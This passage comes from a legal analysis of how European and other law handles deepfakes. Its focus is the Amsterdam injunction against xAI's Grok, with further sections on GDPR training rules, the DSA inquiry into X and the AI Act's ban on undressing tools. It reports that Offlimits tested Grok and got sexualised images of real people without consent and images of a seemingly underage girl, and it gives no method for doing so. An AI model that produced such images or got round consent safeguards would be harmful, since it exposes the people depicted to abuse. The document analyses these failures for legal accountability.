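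Offlimits had also tested Grok on 9 March, three days before the hearing, and obtained a sexualised video of a real person without Grok checking whether that person agreed. Days earlier, the companies' lawyers had written that they "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok allowed this. A second set of images showed a girl who, according to Offlimits, looked about 14. The judge did not decide whether these images were illegal, because the girl was fictional and nobody could establish her age, but they still showed that users could test the limits.

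The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok inside X had refused them. The judge found this insufficient, partly because they had not tested requests that mentioned the ages of minors. They had a good reason not to, since producing the material would be a crime, but without testing they could not be certain that Grok would refuse those requests.

Offlimits therefore had to show reasonable doubt about whether the safeguards worked, without having to prove how often they failed. The companies, which had the test data, then had to show in concrete terms that their measures worked. This is an interim judgment, and the companies could present more evidence in a full trial.

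Their other defence was that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. xAI has maintained this position, and in July it sued a man in South Carolina for allegedly making child sexual abuse material with Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*). The Amsterdam judge held that this defence could not prevent an injunction, whoever might be liable for the images. Because xAI controls what Grok can do, it is the obvious party to prevent unlawful images.

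The judge called xAI an internet intermediary, a milder description than the Munich judges gave Google when they treated its summaries as Google's own statements. Victims seeking damages from xAI would still have to establish that it is liable.

### What xAI would have to change

The order requires xAI to stop producing the images and to confirm in writing to Offlimits how it has done so, but it does not prescribe a technical solution. Offlimits had asked for a deadline of ten working days, and Jahangir reports one, but the order itself contains none.

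The judge's criticisms suggest that a convincing answer would cover every route to the model, including the separate app, and present test results rather than a list of measures. It would claim no more than the tests support. A company that cannot lawfully test for child sexual abuse material could test how its filters handle lawful images of young-looking adults, and disclose what remains uncertain.

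Consent is harder to build into a product. The order allows xAI to undress people in images if they have explicitly agreed, and it does not ban sexual images as such. Offlimits argued that Grok must verify consent each time a user supplies a picture of somebody for a sexual image. A tick box would not prove consent, because the user who ticks it has a motive to lie. A real check would have to confirm that the person giving permission is the person in the photograph, probably by comparing faces. xAI would then be collecting more sensitive data to comply with a data protection ruling. Refusing all sexual edits of photographs of real people would be simpler, and few users would have a strong claim to the lost feature.

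The limit by place of residence has the widest effect. Earlier Dutch orders required websites to make content inaccessible to internet users in the Netherlands, which a company can do by checking where a user connects from. The ban on undressing instead depends on where the person in the picture lives, and a user in Brazil can upload a photograph of somebody who lives in Utrecht. Since Grok does not have information about where the people in a photograph live, Offlimits (2026) concludes that xAI may no longer offer the function anywhere in the world.

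Offlimits reads the order as reaching beyond the Netherlands, though the judge did not put it in those words. *The Amsterdam District Court issued an immediate ban on Grok-generated sexual deepfakes* (Golunova, 2026) more cautiously describes a ban in the Netherlands. Offlimits is probably right in practice, because if xAI only blocked Dutch users, it would still breach the order whenever someone elsewhere used Grok to undress a Dutch resident in an image. For child sexual abuse material, the order is limited to the Netherlands, so blocking Dutch users might be enough for images of invented children.

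### Is complete prevention too much to ask?

At the hearing, xAI argued that it could not stop all abuse of its tools and should not pay for what malicious users do, according to Cyprus Mail's *Dutch court rules against Grok over AI generated undressing images* (2026). xAI is right that it cannot stop all abuse, because people can ask for an image in countless ways and a filter that catches almost all of them will still miss some.

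The judge did not really answer this point. He or she treated it mainly as contradicting the companies' other claims, and added that they will owe no penalties if, as they say, they have made the images impossible. This does not help a company whose good safeguards fail once a month. Read literally, the order imposes the same penalty for one unlawful image in a day as for ten thousand.

The order's wording and Dutch law both soften this. The order prohibits the use of a "functionality" that undresses people, so xAI could argue that an isolated failure does not mean the function still exists. Under Dutch law, as in France, a defendant can also ask the judge to lift or reduce a penalty if it cannot comply.

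The defence is weaker for xAI than for a more careful company. Full prevention is impossible only if xAI keeps letting users edit photographs of people, and it could switch that feature off. Vergnolle cites reports that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

The revised EU AI Act deals with the problem better. Since 2 December 2026 it has banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or intimate images of identifiable people without consent, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation prohibiting nudification apps* and the European Parliament's *AI Act*. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *The 2026 revision of the AI Act* explains that the ban also applies to systems without "reasonable and adequate" safeguards, which must reliably prevent such images, account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that comes to light. Under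 this standard, one failure that the company promptly corrects would probably not be a breach, but leaving an entire app without safeguards probably would be. A Dutch judge deciding whether xAI owes penalties could reasonably apply a similar test.

### Penalties and appeal

Each of the three companies risks up to €10 million, as PPC Land's *Dutch court bans Grok from generating non consensual nude images* (2026) also reports. Offlimits would receive the money. At €100,000 a day, a company would reach its maximum after 100 days. According to the summons, xAI raised $20 billion in new investment in January, so the maximum is not much of a threat by itself, though Offlimits could ask the court for more.

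Dutch penalties become payable as soon as a defendant disobeys an order that a bailiff has served on it. The claimant does not need a second judgment, but must prove the breach if the defendant disputes it and must collect each payment within six months. The companies had four weeks to appeal. By early December 2026, there appeared to be no public report of an appeal or of any penalty falling due. xAI may have complied, or Offlimits may have accepted xAI's written explanation instead.

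### If the claim had rested on a personality right

The GDPR let the judge avoid a difficult part of cross-border law. Claimants must usually sue in the defendant's courts, but in *eDate* (2011) the Court of Justice made a large exception for violations of personality rights online. Victims may sue where they have their "centre of interests", which is usually where they live, and that court can rule on all the damage. Courts in other EU countries where people can see the material may rule only on the damage in their own country.

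Treppoz (2026), in *Deepfakes and Private International Law*, calls this a small revolution. *eDate* interprets EU rules that apply to defendants in the EU, but Treppoz expects national rules to produce much the same result against an American company. The Court of Justice has also held that only a court with jurisdiction over the whole damage may order the removal of online content, and that EU law does not prevent such an order from having worldwide effect.

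The court must also decide which country's law applies. The Rome II Regulation leaves out personality rights, so each EU country uses its own rules. Italian courts apply the law of the victim's nationality to determine whether the right exists. Treppoz gives the example of a fake of the influencer Khaby Lame. If Lame lived in Italy but had only Senegalese nationality, an Italian judge would have to ask whether Senegalese law gives him a personality right.

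French courts apply the law of the place where the wrong occurred. In a 1988 case over photographs of Farah Diba, widow of the last Shah of Iran, a French newspaper argued that Iranian law did not recognise the right she claimed. The Court of Cassation applied French law because the newspaper had published the pictures in France. An online wrong is harder to locate, and a French draft code would place it at the victim's centre of interests. A French actress could then sue in France, under French law, over a fake made in America and ask for its removal worldwide.

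The Amsterdam judge did not have to resolve these questions. The GDPR applied directly to the undressing claim, and for the tort claim the judge found that both sides had assumed Dutch law applied, which amounted to a choice of law. The judgment therefore offers little guidance to someone who sues a foreign developer over a cloned voice under a personality right alone.

### Enforcing the order in the United States

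Treppoz warns that such an order may be quite weak if it needs recognition in the United States. No treaty obliges American courts to enforce Dutch judgments. State laws on foreign judgments mostly cover awards of money and exclude fines and other penalties, so Offlimits could have trouble enforcing both the ban and the €100,000 daily penalty there.

Other precedents suggest that such an order may be hard to enforce in the United States. In 2000 a Paris court ordered Yahoo to block French users from auctions of Nazi memorabilia, and a federal judge in California found the order unenforceable under the First Amendment. An appeals court later dismissed Yahoo's case without settling the question. In 2017, after Canada's Supreme Court upheld a worldwide order against Google's search results, another Californian judge blocked its enforcement, relying on the American safe harbour for online services.

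A 2010 federal statute also bars American courts from enforcing foreign defamation judgments that do not meet American free speech standards, which would hinder Campact if it tried to enforce its Hamburg order in California. The Amsterdam order has better prospects on this point because American law also prohibits much of the material.

Victims can avoid the problem by suing where the company has its assets, and several have sued in the United States. A British member of parliament has asked the High Court in London to order permanent safeguards in Grok (Stanciuc, 2026, *UK MP asks High Court to force xAI to stop Grok*). The company denies liability (Claims Journal, 2026, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*).

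Offlimits does not depend entirely on American courts, because it also sued XIUC, the Irish company. If xAI disobeys the order while X still offers Grok in Europe, XIUC owes its own penalties. Once a Dutch court has fixed the amount, Offlimits can collect it in Ireland under EU rules without a new trial. X also earns money from European users and advertisers, which gives the group a reason to comply. A small company that sells an undressing app from outside the EU may have no European affiliate or assets, so a Dutch judgment against it could be very hard to enforce.

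## Do personality rights limit what a model may be trained on?

The orders against xAI and Google concerned what their systems produced. To build such a system, a developer first copies pictures, recordings and text, much of it about real people, into a dataset. The developer then trains a model on the dataset, adjusting the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, until they reflect patterns in the data. Only the third act, producing output, can show a recognisable person to an audience.

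Image-right rules such as section 22 of the German Art Copyright Act and the Danish bill mostly apply only to publication. Neither offers much help to someone who finds holiday photographs of themselves in a training dataset.

Copyright applies earlier than personality rights because it lets the owner control the act of copying. In an opinion of 3 November 2026 on Google's Gemini chatbot, an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice concluded that training a language model involves reproduction (Szpunar (2026), in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar*). However, the copyright in a holiday photograph usually belongs to whoever took it, not to the person in it.

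People who object to collection or training usually rely on the GDPR, because it applies whether or not anybody publishes the data. In Germany, data protection is related to personality rights, since the Constitutional Court derived a right to control one's own data from the general right of personality in 1983. But a court applying the GDPR asks whether the developer had a legal basis for using the data, not whether an audience would recognise the person.

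### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a trained model contains personal data, the GDPR applies to the model itself, and a person can ask the developer to erase their data from it. If the model contains no personal data, the GDPR covers only the dataset and the finished system's inputs and outputs. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in July 2024 that language models contain no personal data because they store fragments of words and the relationships between them rather than information about individuals.

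The Irish authority supervises many of the large American technology companies. It asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national authorities, to settle the question. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects*, adopted on 17 December 2024, the EDPB declined to give one answer for all models.

The EDPB considers that models built to provide information about the people in their training data always contain personal data. Its first example is a model fine-tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. A company that sells a clone of an actor's voice therefore cannot claim that its model is anonymous.

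For other models, the EDPB looks at whether someone could obtain personal data from them. Such data may remain "absorbed" in the parameters even if the model holds no copy of the original text or picture. The model counts as anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting data about people in the training set or of obtaining it through ordinary questions, even by accident. The developer has to support a claim of anonymity with documentation, such as tests of how well the model resists extraction.

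In the Munich copyright case over song lyrics, which is on appeal, the judges found that the model's parameters contained the lyrics. That makes the Hamburg view harder to defend. But famous lyrics appear on thousands of web pages, while a private person's address may appear on only one, and a model is much less likely to reproduce text that appeared only once in its training data. Under the EDPB's test, the same model may therefore contain personal data about a film star but practically none about a private person.

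### Can a developer train without consent?

A developer that collects data from the whole internet cannot ask everybody for consent. It normally relies instead on Article 6(1)(f) of the GDPR, which allows processing for a "legitimate interest". The EDPB sets out three steps:

1. The interest must be lawful, clearly described and real rather than speculative. Developing a conversational assistant can qualify.
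2. The processing must be necessary, so that no less intrusive method would serve the purpose.
3. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the developer's interest.

The third step depends heavily on what people could reasonably expect when they put the data online. The EDPB also considers how sensitive the data is, whether people can object before training starts, and whether the developer limits harmful uses such as deepfakes.

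### The Cologne decision on Meta

In April 2025 Meta announced that it would train its AI on posts, photographs, videos and recordings that adult users in the EU had made public on Facebook and Instagram. It had postponed a similar plan in June 2024 after the Irish data protection authority raised concerns. The authority allowed the new plan to proceed after Meta added an objection form and measures to remove identifying details.

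The consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW applied for an injunction. The Higher Regional Court in Cologne rejected the application on 23 May 2025, four days before the training was due to begin.

The judges accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in an assistant adapted to regional habits, and saw no reliable alternative to using its users' data. In balancing the interests, they distinguished between posts made before and after 26 June 2024, the starting date in Meta's first announcement. People who posted after that date had to expect AI training. People who had posted earlier did not have to expect it, but they had about six weeks to object or make their posts private.

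The decision is weakest on people who appear in someone else's posts. A woman whose cousin posted her picture on Facebook cannot use the cousin's objection form, and she may not have an account of her own. The judges acknowledged that people in her position cannot prevent the training, but allowed it because the pictures were already public and a single person's details would probably disappear in the mass of data.

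The Cologne judges also had to consider Article 9 of the GDPR, which prohibits processing sensitive data, such as information about health, religion or politics, unless a specific exception applies. The Court of Justice had ruled in an earlier case against Meta that one sensitive item can make the processing of a whole dataset unlawful if the company collected everything together and could not separate it. The judges thought a literal reading of Article 9 would make it impossible to train generative AI on large datasets in the EU. They borrowed a rule from a case on search engines and held that, for information about third parties, the prohibition applies only once the person concerned asks for removal.

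That comparison is not convincing. People can search for their own name and ask the search engine to remove what appears, but they usually cannot see whether a training dataset includes them, and by the time they find out, the model may already exist. The judges themselves thought the question might have to be referred to the Court of Justice in a full trial.

For people worried about digital replicas, the most important part of the decision may be that the judges did not weigh harm the finished model might later cause, such as disinformation. They left it out because it was too uncertain and victims could sue over it separately. This makes training easier to justify, but it also means that the decision does not protect a developer when its model imitates somebody.

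The judgment is final, although the parties can still bring full proceedings, according to heise online's *Urgent decision*. In August 2025 the Higher Regional Court in Schleswig dismissed another urgent application against Meta, from the Dutch foundation SOMI, because the matter was no longer urgent, so it did not decide whether the training was lawful.

### What authorities and lawmakers have done since

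Unlike Meta, which had at least some relationship with its users, a developer that scrapes the web (copies pages automatically and in bulk) has no relationship with most of the people whose data it collects. In its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), published for consultation in July, the EDPB still accepts legitimate interest as a possible legal basis. It suggests that developers define precisely what they collect, skip websites that clearly oppose scraping, and delete or anonymise personal data as soon as possible.

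The EDPB also uses the search engine case on sensitive data, but more narrowly than the Cologne judges did. It thinks the case may help a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally and has taken measures to prevent this. The case would probably not help a developer that acts only after a complaint.

On 21 October 2026 the Council of the EU, which represents national governments, agreed its position on changes to the GDPR. A new Article 88bis would state that companies may process personal data to develop and operate AI on the basis of legitimate interest. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) explains that the article would write into law a basis that many developers already rely on but whose legality is disputed.

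The Austrian privacy group noyb calls the plan a "digital expropriation". It argues that the article would make AI processing lawful almost automatically, even for decades-old chats and for people who have never been customers of an AI company. *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that Article 6 would remain the legal basis and that people would keep their right to object. If so, courts could still find that a particular person's interests outweigh the company's, but it would be much harder to argue that training needs consent. Parliament expects to adopt its position in February 2027, and the text could change before it becomes law.

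### Brazil's suspension of Meta's training

Brazil's data protection agency, ANPD, also dealt with Meta's plans, but it stopped the training first. Meta changed its privacy policy in June 2024 so that it could train generative AI on Brazilian users' public posts. On 2 July ANPD published an order suspending this and set a fine of 50,000 reais for each day of noncompliance.

ANPD's main objections resembled the arguments in Cologne. Meta relied on legitimate interest as its legal basis. Brazilian law does not accept that basis for sensitive data, which photographs and posts can reveal. Meta had not explained the change clearly and had made it too difficult to object. ANPD was also concerned about children's data.

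Meta switched off its generative AI features in Brazil later that month and proposed a compliance plan. ANPD lifted the suspension on 30 August. Meta had to notify users by email and in its apps, offer a simpler objection form that people without an account could also use, and leave out the data of under-18s until the agency reached a final decision. Brazil therefore reached much the same compromise as the EU, in which Meta may train without consent but must let people refuse. The form for people without an account protects third parties better than the arrangement the Cologne judges accepted.

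### Erasure, correction and the Holmen complaint

The GDPR lets people object to the use of their data, have inaccurate data corrected and, on certain grounds, have data erased. These rights work reasonably well on a dataset if the developer can find the person in it, but they work badly on a trained model. Each training example slightly changes a great many parameters, and later examples change them again, so there is no record of one person to delete.

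The most reliable solution is to remove the person's data and retrain the model from scratch, which can cost as much as the original training. Researchers are also developing "unlearning" methods, which train an existing model further to remove specific information. It is hard to prove that these methods remove the information rather than hide it, and they may damage the model's other capabilities. A filter on the output is cheap, but it leaves the model unchanged. Meta told the Cologne judges that it would leave deleted data out of future training, so that the information would gradually fade.

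The EDPB says that authorities can order a developer that trained its model unlawfully to erase part of the dataset or, where that is impossible, the whole dataset or even the model. The order must be proportionate, and an authority can consider whether retraining would be enough. Erasing a large general model because of one person would rarely be proportionate. This problem does not arise with a model that imitates a single voice, because the developer can delete the whole model.

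Correction is even harder when the model has invented the information. Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was. It answered that he had murdered two of his sons, tried to murder the third and received a 21-year prison sentence. The story was false, but it correctly gave the number and sex of his children and his home town, according to Euronews (2025).

A German court could treat this as a false statement under personality law, but Holmen relied on data protection law. noyb's *Complaint* (2025), filed for him with the Norwegian authority on 20 March, alleges that OpenAI violated the GDPR's principle that personal data must be accurate. noyb wants the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust its model. The EDPB's opinion gives the complaint some support, since it also treats inaccurate information that somebody can obtain from a model as personal data.

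Heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* reports that ChatGPT no longer tells the false story that Holmen is a murderer, and that noyb attributes this to the chatbot's access to web searches. Web access may not have changed the underlying model. In an earlier case over a wrong date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts. Blocking would protect Holmen from the false story, but it could also prevent ChatGPT from giving accurate answers about him.

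The Irish authority had taken over the case by June 2025. It was still pending about 20 months after the complaint, according to noyb's case page.

### Could training itself infringe a personality right?

No court appears to have held that training a model infringes a personality right when the model never imitates the person. The Beijing judgment for the voice actor Yin comes closest, but the developer was also selling a recognisable copy of her voice. The same court treated feeding Liao's costume videos into software as unlawful in itself, but only under the rules on personal information.

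A claimant would start with the laws that apply before publication. The French image right covers keeping and reproducing a picture, as a developer does when copying one into a dataset. China's Civil Code forbids making a person's likeness without consent, but a court might not regard copying existing pictures into a dataset as making a likeness. In Germany, the claimant could cite the Dietrich ruling, since a developer that builds a paid product from someone's recordings is arguably using their voice commercially, even if the product doesn't sound like any particular person.

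There is also a practical reason to allow a claim at the training stage, while there is still only one copy of the model. Once a developer has published a model for anyone to download, an order against the developer cannot recall the copies. Section 1004 also covers feared infringements, so a German voice actor could try to stop a company from training a clone without arguing that training is itself an infringement.

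The argument against applying personality rights to training is that they protect how a person appears to other people. *Deepfakes, the Right of Publicity, and the Right to One's Own Image* (Karabegovic, 2026) concludes that European image rights and the American right of publicity both protect people from having their identity appropriated without authorisation. A model that has learned what a chin looks like from ten million faces has not obviously appropriated anybody's identity. The Cologne judges also thought that training on public posts intruded only slightly on the people concerned, which would count in the developer's favour when a German court weighs the interests. A developer would also argue that a national court should not use a personality right to prohibit what the GDPR permits, since the EU adopted common rules so that data could move freely between its members.

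The argument against letting personality rights limit training is stronger for general-purpose models. Each person contributes very little to such a model, and data protection law was designed to address the objection that they never agreed. The case for a limit is stronger when a company trains a model to reproduce one person, because imitation is the purpose of the training and most of the product's value comes from that person's data. The Seoul court distinguished consent to training from consent to selling a near-identical voice, which suggests that judges will look at what a developer intends to make. A German or French court could reasonably forbid the training of a model that imitates one person without waiting for the first recording to appear.

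## Do these rights give powers to regulators, or only to the people harmed?

A personality right gives a claim to the person it protects, and regulators need a separate statute before they can act. A data protection authority, for example, can order a developer to delete a model, but it cannot sue on behalf of the voice actor whom the model imitates. If Manfred Lehmann had ignored the two videos that used his voice, no German agency could have enforced his right for him.

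People other than the person harmed can sometimes bring the claim. In Italy, the power to consent to the use of a dead person's image passes to the spouse and children or, if there are none, to parents and siblings, as DLA Piper explains. Spain's 1982 act comes closest to giving a public authority power, because it lets the public prosecutor defend a dead person's honour and image when nobody else is left to do so. Associations can also sue in some countries, as Offlimits did in Amsterdam over Grok. In the neighbouring field of misleading advertising, Germany has no regulator to enforce the rules, so competitors, consumer bodies and industry associations have to go to court, according to A&O Shearman's *Zooming in on AI*.

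### Who enforces the EU's rules

EU law protects many of the same interests through rules that public authorities enforce:

| Rules | Enforcer | Who must comply | Maximum fine | What the victim can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | National data protection authorities | Anyone who decides why and how to use personal data, except for purely private purposes | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover | Complain, or sue for compensation |
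| DSA | European Commission for the largest platforms, national regulators for the rest | Online services that carry other people's material | 6% of worldwide turnover | Complain; users can also sue for compensation |
| AI Act: labelling | National authorities or the Commission's AI Office | Developers and deployers | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Complain |
| AI Act: ban on undressing tools | National authorities or the AI Office | Developers and deployers | €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover | Complain |

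Where the table gives two figures, the higher one is the limit for a large company. The money goes to public budgets, not to victims.

The GDPR gives victims the most options. Article 82 lets them claim compensation for non-material damage. The Court of Justice held in 2023 that they must prove some actual damage, but that it need not be serious. They can also complain to a data protection authority for free, though they may wait a long time. If the company has its main European office in another EU country, that country's authority usually takes the lead, which is why Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint about ChatGPT moved from Norway to Ireland.

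### Italy's order against an undressing app

A company without any European office has no lead authority, so each national authority can act against it directly. In October 2025 the Italian data protection authority, the Garante, issued an urgent provisional order against Clothoff, an AI undressing service run by a company in the British Virgin Islands. The order restricted how the service used Italian users' data. Anybody could use Clothoff to make fake nudes, even of children, and it did not check whether the person in the photograph had agreed.

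Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, said the danger was to human dignity as well as privacy. The threat to dignity was a reason for urgency, but the Garante's power to act came from the GDPR. As in Brazil, the regulator could act without a victim coming forward.

The order concerns Italian users, so read literally it does little for a woman in Milan if someone abroad uploads her photograph. The Amsterdam order against xAI, by contrast, protects Dutch residents wherever the user is. The Garante also has few means of collecting a fine from a company with no assets in the EU.

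### The DSA inquiry into X

Article 34 of the DSA requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their services create, both every year and before introducing a function likely to have a critical effect on those risks. Article 35 requires them to reduce the risks they find. The DSA does not require the Commission to decide whether a particular fake infringes somebody's rights.

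On 26 January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into whether X met these duties when it built Grok into the platform (European Commission, *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act*, 2026). The Commission said the risks, which include manipulated sexual images and possible child sexual abuse material, "seem to have materialised" (Law Society of Ireland, *X faces probe over Grok roll-out in EU*, 2026). The Commission is checking whether X submitted a specific risk assessment before the launch, and how it dealt with gender-based violence and harm to users' well-being. Ireland's media regulator is helping (The Paypers, *European Commission probes X over Grok under Digital Services Act*).

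Much depends on whether Grok counts as part of X for this purpose. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual risk reports mentions Grok. After examining the corporate and technical links between the two, Vergnolle concludes that X should have included Grok because it is either part of X's service or a related system. One report also rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a low risk. If the Commission accepted the omission of Grok, a platform could leave its riskiest product out of its risk assessment.

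The inquiry had produced no outcome by 3 December, but ten months is not unusual for a DSA case. The Commission opened a case against Meta in April 2024 and did not publish preliminary findings on scam advertisements, some of which used AI imitations of public figures, until 3 December 2026 (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act*, 2026). Meta can still reply before any decision. An earlier case against X over its blue ticks and advertising archive took two years to reach a €120 million fine in December 2025.

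The DSA also has a gap, because it binds X as a platform and so applies to Grok only through X. A small website that edits a photograph to undress the person shown, then returns it to the uploader, does not have to assess or reduce these risks.

### Labels for deepfakes

The AI Act regulates developers directly. Article 50 requires developers to make their systems mark output in a form that software can detect, and requires deployers who publish a deepfake to tell the audience that AI made or altered it. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the AI Act, began enforcing these duties with national authorities on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

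Developers of systems already on the market by then had until 2 December to add the machine-readable marks, according to Lewis Silkin's *Council of the EU gives AI Omnibus final green light* (2026). That delay did not apply to the deployers' duty to disclose deepfakes, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Makers of obviously artistic or satirical works must still disclose that they used AI, but can do so in a way that does not spoil the work. Private individuals are not deployers, so they do not have to label anything.

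Law firms disagree about whether very large platforms must label deepfakes. A&O Shearman lists a duty to label those that users could take for genuine, while DLA Piper says that the Digital Services Act contains no direct labelling duty. DLA Piper's reading is closer to the text, since Article 35 mentions such labels only as one way of reducing risks.

Labelling protects the audience more than the person imitated. A labelled clone of Lehmann's voice would comply with Article 50 but probably still infringe his personality right.

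### The ban on undressing tools

The AI Act's newest prohibition, by contrast, depends on the consent of the person shown. The Commission's November 2025 proposal to simplify the act did not include it. The Council and Parliament each added a version in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. The Brussels Times' *Court bans Grok from publishing deepfake nudes without consent* (2026) reports that Parliament backed its version by 569 votes to 45 on 26 March, the same day as the Amsterdam judgment. That vote only set Parliament's position for negotiations with the Council.

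The final text is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted on 8 July, and the ban has applied since 2 December. It covers AI systems that generate or manipulate realistic images, video or audio showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or showing the person in sexually explicit activity, without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material. A developer may not put a system on the market in either of two situations:

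- Producing such material is the system's intended purpose.
- The system's design or functions make such material a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification, and the developer lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent it reliably and to correct misuse.

The second situation matters most for general image generators. The regulation's recitals, which explain its purpose, suggest safeguards such as cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering prompts and outputs, and acting on reports of abuse. The safeguards must match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. A company that offers its model through its own website can also track misuse. If anyone can download the model, the company is expected to take only corrective steps that are reasonable for that kind of release.

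The recitals also help with a problem from the Amsterdam case, where the companies had not tested how Grok handled requests mentioning minors' ages. The ban on child sexual abuse material has an exception where national law allows a defence, and the recitals give testing a system's safeguards as an example. A developer in a country without such a defence still could not lawfully run these tests.

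A deployer violates the ban only by using a system to make such material. The ban does not cover a teenager who uses AI to make a fake nude from a classmate's photograph, so the classmate must rely on criminal law or a civil claim.

The ban also does not cover cartoonish pictures, or realistic ones that do not reveal intimate parts. It would therefore not apply to a fake picture of a colleague in a bikini, although X's measures in January targeted edits that put real people in revealing clothes. The colleague's right to her own image would still apply if somebody published the picture, and the recitals state that the ban does not affect national remedies for image, privacy and dignity.

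### Enforcing the ban

The AI Office alone supervises AI systems built into very large platforms, and most systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model. Grok on X fits both descriptions. National authorities supervise most other undressing sites. They can also ask the AI Office to look into a system it supervises, and it must answer within four months. The AI Office can inspect premises, demand access to a system, order changes, and impose fines and daily penalties. For AI inside a large platform, however, supervision starts with the platform's own risk report under the DSA, which is of little use if it omits the AI.

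*EU bans AI ‘nudification’ but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that nine of the ten leading undressing sites were still online on the afternoon of 2 December. The figure comes from research that Green members of the European Parliament commissioned from Agora Digitale Transformation, a German think tank. The ten sites drew more than six million visits from the EU in October. A check on one afternoon is little evidence of how the ban will work, but the operators had known since July when it would take effect.

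*EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Commission has asked Google, Apple and Meta how such apps reach people through their services. This is sensible because an anonymous operator may ignore a fine but still needs app stores and advertisements to find customers.

Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed new rules or only firmer enforcement of existing ones. The doubt is fair for Grok on X, because the DSA already required X to assess and reduce the risk. The ban does more against standalone undressing sites, which the DSA's risk rules do not cover.

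### Compensation and the Product Liability Directive

Because the AI Act gives victims no claim for damages, a person shown in a fake picture needs another legal basis for compensation. The EU's new Product Liability Directive may seem to offer one. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, and does not require the victim to prove fault.

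But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. Personal injury includes medically recognised harm to psychological health. A victim who proves one of these harms can also claim for the resulting distress, as far as national law allows. Under the recitals, privacy infringements do not trigger liability by themselves. Harm to dignity is not on the list of covered damage, so humiliation alone does not trigger liability either.

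Suppose a woman becomes clinically depressed after colleagues circulate a fake nude of her. She could sue the developer of the image generator if she can show that the generator was defective and that the defect caused her illness. The developer's liability would not be reduced because a user typed the request, since the directive doesn't allow a reduction where a defect and someone else's act together caused the damage. To show the defect, she could argue that the generator breached the new ban, because courts must presume that a product is defective if it breaks mandatory safety requirements meant to prevent the harm in question. No court has yet decided whether the ban is such a requirement.

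If the same woman is ashamed and angry but not ill, she has no claim under the directive. She keeps her claims under personality law and Article 82 of the GDPR, but damages under these usually depend on fault. Brazil's consumer code goes further, because its liability without fault also covers moral damage.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped with fault-based claims. The Commission put it forward in September 2022 and announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw it, because it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have applied to any damage that national law compensates, including harm to privacy, and made two things easier to prove.

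Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, such as those used in recruitment and credit scoring. They would also have presumed a link between a company's fault and the AI's output. The victim would still have had to prove that the company breached a duty meant to prevent the damage, that the breach had probably influenced the output, and that the output caused the damage.

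The loss of the directive has a limited effect on claims over digital replicas. An ordinary image or voice generator is not a high-risk system, so the disclosure rule would not have applied to it, and the presumption would have applied only if a judge found it excessively difficult for the victim to prove the causal link. The directive also would not have created a new right to damages or affected injunctions.

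The directive would have been most useful alongside the new ban. If Grok had made a fake nude picture of a woman, she could have proved that xAI lacked the required safeguards, and the judge could then have presumed that this failure led to the picture. Without the directive, she depends on how far her own country's courts relax the rules of proof.

### Are courts faster than regulators?

In its own case, Offlimits was right to expect a court to act faster. The Commission had opened its inquiry nine days before Offlimits first wrote to the companies, but the Amsterdam judgment came more than eight months before the Commission's latest published step.

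The comparison is somewhat unfair to the Commission, which is working towards a final decision on how X manages risk, while Offlimits sought a narrow interim order. Ordinary lawsuits, such as Lehmann's, can be just as slow. Regulators can also move quickly. The Garante did, and Brazil's authorities made their first demands of X within weeks of the scandal. Speed seems to depend more on whether an urgent procedure is available and used than on who brings the case.

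The better argument for regulators is that lawsuits burden victims. A&O Shearman compares removing fakes to "whack-a-mole", because the same file can reappear on another site. A regulator can act without waiting for a victim, and it can examine the system itself, whereas Offlimits had to test Grok from outside.

A regulator can decide not to act, but a judge has to rule on a claim that a victim properly brings. This difference matters when governments disagree about enforcement. Vergnolle describes intense pressure from the US administration on European regulators to scale back the DSA, and a private claimant is much less exposed to that pressure.

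A decision against X could make private claims easier, because national courts must not contradict a Commission decision under the DSA on the same matter. But Article 54 of the DSA gives people who use the service the right to compensation. If Grok digitally undressed a woman who has no X account, she would probably have to sue under her own country's law, using the decision as evidence that X had broken its duties.

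## Do civil-law countries have legal tools that American, British and Indian law lacks?

If the woman whom Grok undressed lived in New York, London or Delhi, she could not rely on a German or French personality right there. How much protection she would lose depends on the kind of fake. For an intimate image, American and English law would give her good claims against whoever posted it. She would lose more if the fake were a joke that made no money, or if she wanted a judge to stop a false statement before a full trial. American claimants also have advantages of their own, including statutes aimed at companies that make cloning and undressing tools.

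### What an American claimant has to show

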